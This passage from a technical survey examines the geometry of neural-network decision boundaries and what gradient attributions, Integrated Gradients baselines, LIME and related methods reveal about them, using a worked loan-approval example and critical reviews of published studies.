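Every distance is an upper bound, because the search can miss a closer boundary point. The boundary is still close, but comparisons are affected, since a network on which the search performs badly will look more robust than it is. Search errors can also inflate the count of directions, because if the first direction is slightly off the true normal vector, a later one can reach the same flat piece of boundary at a slant.

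Paiton and colleagues consider two earlier explanations refuted: that adversarial examples are isolated points (Szegedy and colleagues, 2014), and that they come from sharp protrusions of the boundary (Yu and colleagues, 2019). For these networks, the results count strongly against isolated points. Calling both explanations refuted is a strong claim to base on 100 images and one training run per CIFAR-10 network, although results on MNIST varied little over five runs. Unlike on CIFAR-10, the search on MNIST found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits.

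A single direction therefore rarely describes the boundary around an image. An explanation based on the normal vector at the nearest boundary point leaves out dozens of other directions in which a small change to the image would also change the network's answer. These directions can lead to different classes, so an explanation of why the network chose "dog" over "cat" may not cover the nearby boundary with "deer".

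### Measuring curvature

Curvature is undefined at the corners of a ReLU network's boundary, so Paiton and colleagues trained networks with a smooth replacement for the ReLU. Near a boundary point, they treat the boundary as the graph of a height function g over a plane. With the axes rotated so that the graph is level at that point, the curvatures are the eigenvalues of −H, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of g. Each eigenvalue measures how much the boundary bends along one of the principal directions. On a sphere of radius 10, for example, every curvature has size 1/10.

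The measurements covered 50 images and ten directions for each. The boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than between two ordinary test images. It was also more curved within the subspaces the search had found than within random ones, which fits the earlier finding of a few sensitive, curved directions.

Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places. The training method affected distance and curvature far more than the network's design or test accuracy did. A check on a larger network gave similar curvatures, but it covered only ten images.

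Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier curvature formulas are wrong, including the one that Poole and colleagues used for random networks. They test the formulas on spheres, where the true curvature is known. On a circle of radius 0.1, where the true curvature is 10, they report an average error of 5 for Poole's formula. The formula returns an extra zero for the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and averaging that zero with the correct value produces exactly this error. The same explanation fits their other test spheres, so the criticism hardly affects Poole's finding that the largest curvatures grow with depth.

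The objection is more serious for a formula that Fawzi and colleagues print, which omits a division by the gradient's length. Their curvature values are reliable only if their code included that division.

### Distance and useful features

The boundary is close in some directions and distant in others. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) relate this difference to the features that help a network tell the training classes apart.

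They measure an input's margin in a direction, which is its distance to the boundary when it can move only in that direction. P's distances of 2 along debt and 3 along missed payments are two such margins. If the network also received a postcode and gave it a weight of zero, changing the postcode would never bring the input to the boundary, so the margin along it would be infinite.

To find out whether training produces this pattern, they made an artificial dataset with 100 dimensions. One direction separated the two classes perfectly and the other 99 held only noise. They trained a network with ten hidden layers of 500 units and estimated its margins for 1,000 inputs:

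- Along the useful direction, the median margin was 2.5.
- When the search could use all 99 noise directions together, it was 12.4.
- In a subspace of three noise directions, it was 102.
- In a random three-dimensional subspace, which partly overlapped the useful direction, it was 27.9.

The network's boundary cut across the useful direction, and changes in other directions barely affected its output. Someone who measured only random directions would not have discovered how close the boundary was. Measuring an image network one pixel at a time could similarly miss a nearby boundary if the network relies on patterns that extend over many pixels.

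Nobody knows in advance which directions are useful in real images, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided images into patterns of different fineness, from broad patches of light and dark (low frequencies) to pixel-by-pixel detail (high frequencies). Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins for broad patterns and large margins for fine detail. The margins were more even for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

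These differences could have come from the design of the networks instead of the data. To check, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins largely moved with the information to its new frequencies, though the new pattern of margins was not an exact reversal of the old one.

In a second test, they removed the fine detail from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on these images had much larger margins for fine detail and still classified 89.67% of test images correctly. Because they changed the data and measured how the boundary changed, this is better evidence than a correlation between margins and features would be.

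A small margin can therefore indicate that a network uses a pattern, but the pattern may mean nothing to a person. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that shifting the training examples slightly in some directions can greatly change the boundary in perpendicular directions, and that adversarial training works through this sensitivity. In an ImageNet network, adversarial training increased the margin most for fine detail, where the margin was already much larger than the alterations used in training.

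### Equal accuracy, different boundaries

The income-and-debt network and the rule "approve if income exceeds debt by more than $10,000" would have the same accuracy on a test set with no debts above $20,000. But for an applicant with a debt of $40,000, the rule requires an income above $50,000 and the network requires one above $70,000.

Networks can differ in this way even when they have the same design and training data. Sarwate (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, lists several sources of chance in training, including the initial weights, the order of the examples and the timing of parallel computation. *Anti-Distillation* (2020) reports that repeated training on the same examples can give models with equal average accuracy whose predictions on individual examples differ by as much as the size of the predictions themselves.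 Somepalli and colleagues studied this reproducibility through decision boundaries in a 2022 paper, which *SplineCam* (2023) cites, under the title *Can neural nets learn the same model twice?*

More accurate networks might still have simpler boundaries. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, tested this by estimating the high-dimensional equivalent of the boundary's surface area. A thin layer extending a distance ε on both sides of a surface has a volume of about 2ε times the surface's area, so they estimated this area by sampling 100,000 points in chosen parts of the input space and counting how many were within ε of a boundary.

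One study varied dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and trained ten networks at each setting. In convolutional networks, which suit images, the boundary near the training data was smallest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. But between the classes, the boundary generally grew as dropout increased.

Non-convolutional networks showed no consistent pattern. On MNIST, more dropout shrank the boundary between classes under one training algorithm and enlarged it under another, although accuracy peaked at about the same dropout rate in both. According to the article's abstract, boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy in convolutional networks, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

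*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) compares how easily the answers of equally accurate models change. In each model, a pretrained encoder network converts the input to a list of numbers, called its representation, and a single linear layer classifies that list. The paper studies boundaries in the space of these representations, not in the space of pixels or words. A search starts from an input's representation and moves step by step to raise the logit of the second-ranked class. It succeeds if the answer changes within a fixed distance and number of steps.

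On MNIST, two models with different encoders differed by 0.01 in accuracy but by 65 percentage points in their success rates in this search. In other pairs with nearly equal accuracy, success rates differed by 53 points for pictures of simple shapes, 27 for chest X-rays and 19 for film reviews.

Part of these gaps may come from differences in scale. Gemou and colleagues used the same search distance for both encoders, but one encoder may spread its representations over a wider range than the other. That would affect the comparison, just as recording debt in different units changes which boundary point is nearest.

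Their other experiment avoids this problem by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the linear layer from new random starting weights. For one MNIST encoder, accuracy varied by 0.01 but the success rate varied by 22 points. For one encoder of film reviews, accuracy was the same to two decimal places but the success rate varied by 33 points. The success rate varied much less for some combinations, including one for chest X-rays, where it varied by 6 points.

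Even here, the success rate depends on more than the boundary. In a linear layer, larger weights make each step of the search longer, so multiplying all the logits by ten could change the success rate without moving the boundary. But Gemou and colleagues found that success tended to be lower when the average distance to the boundary was larger, which suggests that boundary position explains much of the variation.

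An explanation of one model therefore can't replace an explanation of another with the same accuracy. If a lender retrains its network, the smallest change to an application that would reverse a refusal may be different, even if the network's accuracy stays the same.

### Counterfactuals and the surrounding data

A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that receives a different answer. Gemou and colleagues estimate the distance from an input to a counterfactual by dividing the gap between the top two logits by the length of that gap's gradient. For a linear layer, this gives the exact distance to the boundary between those two classes. The estimate is less reliable when the boundary bends. For P, the formula gives 3/1 = 3, but the boundary is 1.90 units away.

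Crossing the boundary may also lead to a region with no real examples. Gemou and colleagues measure this by the distance to the 20th-nearest example of the new class. This distance and the distance to the boundary together predicted the search's success better than the distance to the boundary alone, and much better than accuracy.

They also added a term to the search that pulls it towards examples of the new class. In one MNIST case, the original search failed to turn an 8 into a 3. The new version succeeded and ended nearer to real 3s, but it also rescaled the step size and search distance, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

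Gemou and colleagues acknowledge that a search can succeed in the representation space even if no corresponding image exists. They illustrate the end of a search with the nearest training image, which is not the counterfactual itself. Offering a person a usable change still requires finding an actual input that the encoder maps across the boundary.

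## When does a gradient attribution describe the boundary?

A gradient attribution scores each input feature by how fast the network's output changes with it. At a point on the decision boundary, the gradient of the logit difference is perpendicular to the boundary, so the attribution gives the boundary's orientation there. But people usually want to explain an input some distance from the boundary, where the gradient can point in a different direction from the boundary's normal vector.

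### The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself. For an output F and an input x, the score of feature i is:

gradient_i(x) = ∂F(x)/∂x_i

For a picture, this gives one score per pixel value, and the resulting saliency map often looks like scattered dots. *SmoothGrad* (2017) makes it clearer by adding random noise to the input n times and averaging the gradients of the noisy copies:

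SmoothGrad_i(x) = (1/n) × Σ ∂F(x + ε_k)/∂x_i, summed over k = 1 to n

Each ε_k is an independent sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the averaged map as slightly less precise about the input itself but much clearer, because the random parts of the gradients cancel out.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients, which compares the input with a reference input x′, called the baseline:

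IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The method multiplies this average by the feature's input value minus its baseline value.

Sundararajan and colleagues average gradients between a baseline x′ and the input x because a network's output can level off. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although x accounts for the whole difference from the output at x = 0. With x′ = 0 as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 1. In general, its scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property they call completeness. The method needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations for one explanation.

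### From one flat boundary to many pieces

Suppose a lender used the score f = 10 − 3 × x1 − x2 for every applicant, where x1 is debt and x2 is missed payments. The gradient would be (−3, −1) everywhere, which is normal to the lender's only decision boundary. SmoothGrad would average identical gradients and return the same vector.

Even here, Integrated Gradients would not quite describe the boundary. For applicant P, who has debt 1 and one missed payment, the baseline with debt 4 and one missed payment gives a score of 9 for debt and 0 for missed payments. Missed payments score zero only because P and the baseline have the same number of them. Wang and colleagues therefore leave out the multiplication by the difference between input and baseline, and compare only the integral of the gradient with the normal vector.

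In the second loan network, the gradient at P is (0, −1), so a gradient attribution gives debt no role in P's approval. But the piece of the boundary nearest to P lies in the other activation region, and its normal vector, (−3, −1), gives debt three times the weight of missed payments.

SmoothGrad partly corrects this. With σ = 1, the noise pushes P's debt above 2 in about 16% of the copies, and the average gradient is about (−0.48, −0.84). (This calculation allows the noise to take features below zero.) More noise increases the weight of debt, but that isn't always an improvement. An applicant with no debt and 3.5 missed payments is closest to the piece of the boundary at x2 = 4, where debt has no role. With σ = 2, SmoothGrad gives this applicant (−0.48, −0.96), which makes debt look half as important as missed payments.

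Indirect evidence suggests that gradients don't point to the nearest boundary in large networks either. Wang and colleagues point out that attacks which recompute the gradient after every small step usually outperform single-step attacks. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, found that searching for the boundary along the straight line given by the gradient of the training loss consistently required larger changes to the image than more elaborate searches did.

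The same experiments show that gradients can still indicate distance to the boundary. Etmann and colleagues tested the distance estimate that Gemou and colleagues later used, the logit gap divided by the length of its gradient. It is exact only if the scores are linear all the way to the boundary, which is rarely true of real networks. But across 1,000 ImageNet validation images, the estimate correlated closely with the distance that a strong attack found. Such an estimate can rank inputs by their distance from the boundary even if it doesn't give the right direction to it.

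### What the baseline changes

For P, Integrated Gradients gives very different answers from two reasonable baselines:

- From an applicant with no debt and no missed payments, it gives (0, −1).
- From an applicant with debt 4 and one missed payment, it gives (6, 0).

On the first path, debt never reaches 2, so the gradient is (0, −1) throughout. The attribution scores add up to −1, which is P's score of 3 minus the baseline's score of 4. The lender approves both applicants and the path between them never meets the boundary, so this attribution compares two approvals.

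The second baseline is an applicant whom the lender refuses, with a score of −3. The path crosses the boundary, and debt receives the whole difference of 6 because it is the only feature that changes. Each attribution correctly explains why P's score differs from that of its baseline applicant. A person who sees the attributions without the baseline can't tell which comparison they describe.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, such as an all-black image, so that the scores account for the network's whole output. They also say that completeness is clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, for example to set an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label. A decision boundary concerns the label, so completeness matters less here.

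With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero because it doesn't differ from the baseline. Wang and colleagues examined photographs of dogs and found that more of the dog's pixels received scores when the baseline was the opposite colour to the dog, while the background received more of the attribution when the two were the same colour.

### Adding the same amount to every logit

The calculations for P used the logit difference, but many saliency methods use the logit of a single class. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows why that is a mistake. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities and the answer unchanged, even though it changes the gradient of each logit.

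Suppose the second lender's refuse logit is always 0, so the approve logit equals f and its gradient at P is (0, −1). Adding 5 × x1 to both logits changes the approve logit's gradient to (5, −1), and someone explaining that logit would report that debt strongly favours approval. But the lender still makes the same decisions with the same probabilities. The refuse logit's gradient is now (5, 0), and subtracting it from the approve logit's gradient gives (0, −1) again.

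The added function can be anything, so the gradient of one logit can be anything too. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that single logits and their gradients are meaningless. Etmann and colleagues likewise argue that only the differences between scores necessarily carry information about the classification decision. The logit difference is therefore the right quantity to explain, and it also equals zero on the boundary. With more than two classes, there are several differences to choose from, and Etmann and colleagues use the one for the class whose boundary is closest according to the distance estimate above.

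Explaining probabilities also avoids the problem. With two classes, the gradient of the log approval probability is the gradient of the logit difference times the refusal probability. For P, the refusal probability is about 4.7%, so the result is (0, −0.047), which has the same direction as the gradient of the logit difference but is much shorter.

Using the logit difference doesn't prevent every distortion. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a small, very rapid wave to the training loss barely changes the loss but can change its gradient greatly. Likewise, adding 0.01 × sin(1000 × x1) to f changes f by at most 0.01, so it can only affect decisions for applicants almost exactly on the boundary. But it changes P's gradient to about (5.6, −1). Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a regular wave, though.

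Single-logit gradients often highlight sensible parts of a picture, even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because they reflect the training data. A logit can be read as the logarithm, up to a constant, of a density that expresses how typical an input is of a class. The logit's gradient then shows which changes would make the input more typical of that class, which may not be the changes that would move it across a boundary.

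To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. One version had ordinary training. In the others, an extra term in the training objective improved the match between the implied density and the data, worsened it, or penalised large gradients. They then set the pixels with the lowest gradient scores to the image's average value and measured how much accuracy the network kept. Gradients from the networks with the improved match and the gradient penalty identified unimportant pixels best, and those from the network with the worsened match did worst.

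They repeated the test on the ordinary network, using each version's gradients to choose which pixels to replace. Gradients from the same two versions again worked best, better even than the ordinary network's own. This makes it harder to treat a saliency map as an account of one particular network, since maps from different networks described the ordinary network's behaviour better than its own map did.

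The experiment doesn't establish that density is the cause. Penalising long gradients worked well without any explicit attempt to match the data, and Srinivas and Fleuret don't settle why. They advise practitioners to avoid tools that use logit gradients. The advice is sound for single logits, but their main argument doesn't apply to logit differences.

### Explaining an input from its nearest boundary point

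Wang and colleagues ask when the gradient at an input is close to the normal vector at the nearest boundary point. Suppose that, within a radius that includes this point, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most λ times the distance from x. Then:

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ × ‖x − x′‖

Here g(x) is the gradient at the input, x′ is the nearest boundary point and n is the gradient at x′. The result follows from the assumption because n is the gradient at another point within the radius.

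The bound can be very loose in a ReLU network, where the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches. The gradient at P changes by 3 just 1 unit away, where debt passes 2, so λ has to be 3. The bound is then 3 × 1.90, or about 5.7, while the gap between the gradient (0, −1) and the normal vector (−3, −1) is 3. The normal vector is 3.16 long, so even an attribution of zero for both features would satisfy the bound. For an applicant with debt 1.99 and one missed payment, λ would have to be 300.

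The bound is useful if the gradient changes slowly or the boundary is very close. Wang and colleagues argue that networks trained to resist adversarial examples have slowly changing gradients, and that this makes their saliency maps easier to interpret. For other networks, they propose two attributions that use the nearest boundary point directly:

- *Boundary-based Saliency Map* takes the gradient at the nearest boundary point. For P, this is (−3, −1).
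- *Boundary-based Integrated Gradients* uses that point as the baseline. For P, this gives (2.4, 0.6).

To check the second result, we take the nearest boundary point, with debt 2.8 and 1.6 missed payments, as the baseline. P differs from it by (−1.8, −0.6). The first unit is on for 4/9 of the path between them, so the average gradient is (−4/3, −1). Multiplying the matching entries gives 2.4 for debt and 0.6 for missed payments. These add up to P's whole score of 3 because f is zero at the baseline.

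The nearest point on a smooth part of the boundary lies along the normal vector, so the difference between the input and the baseline is a multiple of that vector. If the gradient keeps the same direction along the path, each feature's score is a positive multiple of the *square* of its entry in the normal vector. Every score is then positive or zero, so a positive score for debt doesn't mean that more debt would help P. Squaring also gives large entries extra weight. With the linear lender, debt and missed payments would score in the ratio 9 to 1, although the ratio in the normal vector is 3 to 1.

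Explanations of this kind can also change abruptly between similar inputs. Suppose two applicants have each missed two payments, but one owes $5,000 and the other $6,000. The first is slightly closer to the boundary piece x2 = 4, and the second is closer to the other piece. The gradient at the nearest boundary point is (0, −1) for the first applicant and (−3, −1) for the second. Integrating from that point gives attributions of (0, 2) for the first and about (1.38, 0.62) for the second. Debt therefore has no importance in the first explanation but is the most important feature in the second, although the applicants' debts differ by only $1,000.

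A more basic problem is that Wang and colleagues define the boundary-based saliency map using the gradient of the predicted class's logit as the normal vector, when they should use the gradient of the logit difference. This makes no difference for P, because the refuse logit is constant. It does matter for the refused applicant with income 4 and debt 3 in the income-and-debt network. At the nearest boundary point, the gradient of the refuse logit is (0, 1), which gives income no role, while the true normal vector is (1, −2). The method would attribute the refusal to debt alone, even though the shortest route to approval includes $2,000 of extra income.

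### Choosing a baseline on the boundary

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, also recommend a baseline on the boundary. They argue that a baseline should be neutral, and that a network is neutral only where its classes tie. They also require the baseline to lie among the data, since a network's behaviour far from its training examples is unreliable. Of the points that meet both conditions, they choose the one closest to the input.

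The last condition does much of the work. P has many neutral baselines, and they give different attributions:

| Baseline on the boundary (debt, missed payments) | Score for debt | Score for missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 4) | 0 | 3 |
| (2.8, 1.6), the nearest point | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Each pair adds up to 3, so neutrality and completeness together leave open whether debt matters most or not at all.

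Morasso and colleagues find boundary points with Informed Baseline Search. It starts from an example and moves towards a randomly chosen training example of the opposite class, taking longer steps when the network is more confident. If it crosses the boundary, it turns towards an example of the other class, and it stops when both classes have a probability of one half. The user runs it many times and picks the closest result. Because the search moves towards real examples, it tends to stay among the data. Adversarial searches, such as the ones Wang and colleagues use, look for the smallest change and don't move towards real examples.

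Their proof that the search always stops is incomplete. It shows that a step can't have length zero away from the boundary, which doesn't rule out an endless loop. They acknowledge that loops can occur when the program has few target examples, and suggest shrinking the steps over time. But steps that shrink too quickly could leave the search stuck before it reaches the boundary.

On two datasets with two features, the points the program found coincided with the exact boundary SplineCam computed. The other tests used three features and simulated brain images with 5,290 features, of which 53 were informative. For those tests, Morasso and colleagues used a two-dimensional projection to check that the points lay between the classes. In thousands of dimensions, the closest boundary point in a random sample may be much further away than the true nearest one.

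Morasso and colleagues report that their preferred baselines produced only positive scores, while others produced both positive and negative scores, which they treat as evidence of corrupted attributions. When the baseline is the nearest boundary point, positive scores mostly follow from the geometry described above, so they are weak evidence that an attribution is accurate. Morasso and colleagues also want the sign to show which way a feature pushes the answer, for example whether a larger hippocampus points towards a healthy brain or Alzheimer's disease. They therefore advise reading the average gradient separately from the difference between input and baseline. For P, the average gradient is (−4/3, −1), which correctly shows that both features count against approval.

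They state that their tests cover only Integrated Gradients and synthetic data. The guidelines are a reasonable way to make the comparison explicit, but whether they are useful for real medical data remains to be shown.

### The tests on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues tested their methods on 1,500 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet50 (a 50-layer image classifier) had classified correctly. Each photograph had a hand-drawn box around the object. They compared a network trained normally with one trained adversarially, where the training allowed changes of length up to 3 to each image.

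The table gives three of their measures. *Overlap* compares the area of the box with the set of pixels that have positive scores. *Share in box* is the fraction of the total positive score that falls inside the box. *Positive share* is the sum of the positive scores inside the box divided by the sum of the absolute values of all scores inside it.

| Attribution | Ordinary: overlap | Ordinary: share in box | Ordinary: positive share | Adversarial: overlap | Adversarial: share in box | Adversarial: positive share |
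|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the image | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Gradient at the boundary point | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients from the boundary point | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Integrating from the boundary point did best on most measures, although SmoothGrad matched it on share in box for the ordinary network. Its lead was largest in positive share, where it scored 0.87 and the others about 0.50. The method has a geometric advantage on this measure because it tends to produce positive scores wherever a pixel lies. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a boundary baseline may raise this score for reasons unrelated to how well the attribution matches the boundary.

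The gradient at the boundary point did no better than the gradient at the image. This weakens the paper's main claim that adversarially trained networks have clearer maps because their gradients resemble boundary normals. If that were the reason, the ordinary network's normals should also give clear maps, but the gradient at its boundary points put 47% of the positive score inside the box, compared with 60% for the plain gradient of the adversarially trained network. A more natural reading is that adversarial training changes the boundary itself, so that crossing it depends more on the object's own pixels.

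Wang and colleagues conclude instead that one piece of the boundary gives too little information, and that an explanation should combine several nearby pieces, as their integrated version does. This fits the finding of Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues that dozens of perpendicular directions lead from an image to a nearby boundary. But a straight path to the nearest boundary point samples only a few of the pieces.

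The boxes are also a poor standard for judging whether an attribution describes the network. They show where a person sees the object, but a network may rely on the background. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, a correct attribution would highlight the water and score badly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a butterfly image in which a leaf also contributes to the prediction. They turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished the network's errors from the attribution method's. Wang and colleagues themselves found many boxes that missed relevant objects or were too large.

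The distance between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the boundary point is more direct evidence. On ImageNet, this distance averaged 8.48 for the ordinary network and 0.41 for the adversarially trained one. The distance between Integrated Gradients and its boundary version fell from 17.07 to 0.69.

These distances depend on the lengths of the vectors as well as the angle between them. Dividing both logits of the second loan network by 20 would reduce the distance between P's gradient and the normal vector from 3 to 0.15, but the two would still be 72 degrees apart. Adversarial training probably shortens gradients. The average distance to the boundary was 0.55 for the ordinary ResNet50 and 2.62 for the adversarially trained one. If the logit gaps were similar, the adversarially trained network's gradients on the way to the boundary would have to be about a fifth as long. That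 could account for much of the drop, though not necessarily all of it. Measuring the angle instead would have removed the effect of gradient length.

The searches also add uncertainty, because they found a different answer for only 72.1% of images with the ordinary network and 74.1% with the adversarially trained one. For the rest, the program returned the last point of its first search, which isn't a boundary point. Even a perfect search wouldn't guarantee a vector normal to the boundary, because the method uses a single logit.

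Wang and colleagues also examined individual images in the ordinary network. The saliency map tended to match the box better when the gradient was closer to the gradient at the boundary point, with correlations of 0.40 for overlap and 0.46 for share in box. This supports some connection between the two, but the correlation for positive share was weakly negative (−0.19), and the distances are unscaled here too.

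The paper also proves that smoothing a network with noise brings its gradient closer to the gradient at the boundary, but only for a single ReLU unit applied to one weighted sum. The smoothed gradient of such a unit has the same direction everywhere, so the theorem is about its length. For ResNet50, the evidence is an experiment on 500 images, in which the distance between the two gradients fell as the noise increased. Averaging gradients that point in different directions also produces a shorter gradient, so this result too may reflect a change in length rather than direction.

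### Robust networks and maps that resemble the image

Etmann and colleagues offer another explanation for the clearer maps of robust networks. They measure how well a map lines up with the image itself:

alignment(x) = |x · ∇F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖

For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, the alignment equals the distance from x to the boundary. An image further from the boundary therefore has a saliency map that looks more like the image. With a constant term, the two can differ. P's alignment, computed with the gradient (0, −1), is 1, but its distance from the boundary is 1.90.

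Sixteen networks were trained on MNIST and a series of ResNet50 networks on ImageNet, with long loss gradients penalised by different amounts to make some networks more robust than others. On ImageNet, the more robust networks had higher median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose with robustness at first and then levelled off.

The relation was much weaker for individual inputs. Images further from the boundary had higher alignment within a single MNIST network, but there was no visible correlation within an ImageNet network. Etmann and colleagues attribute this difference to the stronger nonlinearity of networks trained on ImageNet. A clear attribution map for one ImageNet photograph is therefore not evidence that the photograph lies far from the boundary.

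Alignment also measures how well the map matches the image, not how well it matches the boundary's normal vector. A map that resembles the object may convince people whether or not it shows what would change the network's answer. Etmann and colleagues caution against equating alignment with interpretability. For example, a black area in an MNIST image adds nothing to the product of image and map, even if the network relies on the absence of a stroke there.

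*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) cites a result from the same year that adversarial training makes saliency maps sparser and more stable when the input changes, but can make them less stable on the output side. A map that stays the same under small changes to the image is easier to read, but it could fail to show a nearby change in the network's answer.

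### Features from the whole boundary

Collecting normal vectors from many boundary points gives a different kind of summary, and this idea predates all of these attribution methods. In *Decision boundary feature extraction for neural networks*, Lee and Landgrebe (1997) started from the principle that the decision boundary contains all the features necessary for classification, where a feature is a direction in the input space that may combine several measurements. They wanted to reduce the number of dimensions in the data, not to explain single decisions.

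The principle holds because moving in a direction perpendicular to every normal vector never crosses the boundary, so a classifier can ignore that direction without changing any answer. If postcode had a weight of zero, its entry in every normal vector would be zero, and the classifier could ignore it. The second loan network has normals along (0, −1) and (−3, −1). These are not parallel, so they span the plane, and the lender needs both debt and missed payments.

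To rank the directions, we can scale each normal vector n to length 1, average the matrix nnᵀ over the boundary and find the eigenvectors of the result. For the second loan network, weighting each piece of the boundary by its length, the eigenvalues are about 0.73 and 0.27. The leading direction gives debt about 1.7 times the weight of missed payments. Debt therefore clearly affects the network's decisions overall, even though the debt component of P's gradient is zero.

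Counting by length treats all parts of the boundary as equally important, including parts with no applicants. The dissertation *Feature extraction and classification algorithms for high-dimensional data* observes that only part of the boundary is effective in separating the classes, and calls that part the effective decision boundary. Morasso and colleagues draw on Lee and Landgrebe when they restrict their baselines to the part of the boundary that lies among the data.

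According to *Analytical Decision Boundary Feature Extraction for Neural Networks* (2000), estimating the normals numerically, as the earlier method did, was slow and inaccurate, so the paper derives them from the network's equations. Woo and Lee (2017) applied the approach to deep networks and reported better classification accuracy with fewer dimensions on standard datasets. This improvement shows that the remaining directions are useful for the task, but not that they reproduce the original network's boundary.

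*Analyzing feature importance with neural-network-derived trees* (2024) comes closer to explanation. It converts a trained network into a tree-like model and calculates an importance score for each feature from the network's local linear formulas and decision boundaries.

All of these summaries describe the network as a whole, so they can't show which change would lead to a refusal for P. They are most useful when the normals share a few directions. If an image network has boundaries in dozens of perpendicular directions around a single picture, the list of necessary directions may be too long to read.

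## What do LIME and Shapley values say about the boundary?

LIME and Shapley values explain an answer by running the network on altered versions of the input and comparing the outputs. Neither needs the network's weights or gradients. They can describe the decision boundary only if some of the altered inputs lie near or beyond it, which depends on choices that a reader of the explanation may never see.

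### Fitting a line around the input

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It fits a linear surrogate model to the network's outputs around one input and reports the surrogate's coefficients as the attribution. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, set out the steps for tables of data:

1. Draw random inputs from a bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and spread as the data.
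2. Run the classifier on each one and record the probability it gives.
3. Give each random input a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original input.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, with a penalty on large coefficients.
5. Report the coefficients.

In the second loan network, the score is f = 4 − 3 × ReLU(x1 − 2) − x2, where x1 is debt and x2 is missed payments. Applicant P has debt 1, one missed payment and a score of 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that LIME fits f itself, draws values evenly from a fixed range, weights them equally and applies no penalty. The coefficients then depend on how far the range of debt extends:

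| Range of debt | Coefficient of debt | Coefficient of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 to 3 | −0.78 | −1 |
| 0 to 4 | −1.50 | −1 |
| 0 to 5 | −1.94 | −1 |

If every sampled applicant has debt below 2, the unit for excess debt stays off and debt gets no weight. A wider range gives debt some weight, but none of these ranges gives the 3 to 1 ratio on the piece of the boundary nearest to P, because they all include applicants with debt below 2. The surrogate from the widest range approves every applicant with no debt, however many payments they have missed, but the lender refuses them after four.

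*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) calls "local" a loose term, since closeness can be defined by any distance measure that suits the application. The user has to choose the measure and the range, and a good choice depends on where the boundary lies, which the user doesn't know.

### Sampling around the boundary instead

Laugel and colleagues tried LIME on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They explained three predictions in places where the boundary runs in different directions, but LIME's three lines had similar slopes and followed the overall trend. They attribute this to LIME drawing inputs from the whole space, and say that weighting those inputs by closeness doesn't fully make up for it.

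Their alternative, Local Surrogate, first finds the boundary by sampling inputs in a growing sphere around the original until the classifier classifies one differently. It then samples evenly around that point and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. For P, the point is close to debt 2.8 and 1.6 missed payments. The boundary is flat within 0.8 of this point, so sampling from a small enough region gives debt and missed payments weights in the ratio 3 to 1.

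They compared the methods on four real datasets, again with random forests. They measured each surrogate's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random input from one class above a random input from the other. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. They computed it within a sphere around each original input, with a radius of 5% of the distance to the furthest example.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME with tuned weighting | Local Surrogate |
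|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The gains are large and consistent, but AUC can be computed only when the sphere contains both predicted classes, and Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a small sphere may not reach the boundary. The gains could also differ for neural networks, because a forest's boundary consists of steps parallel to the axes.

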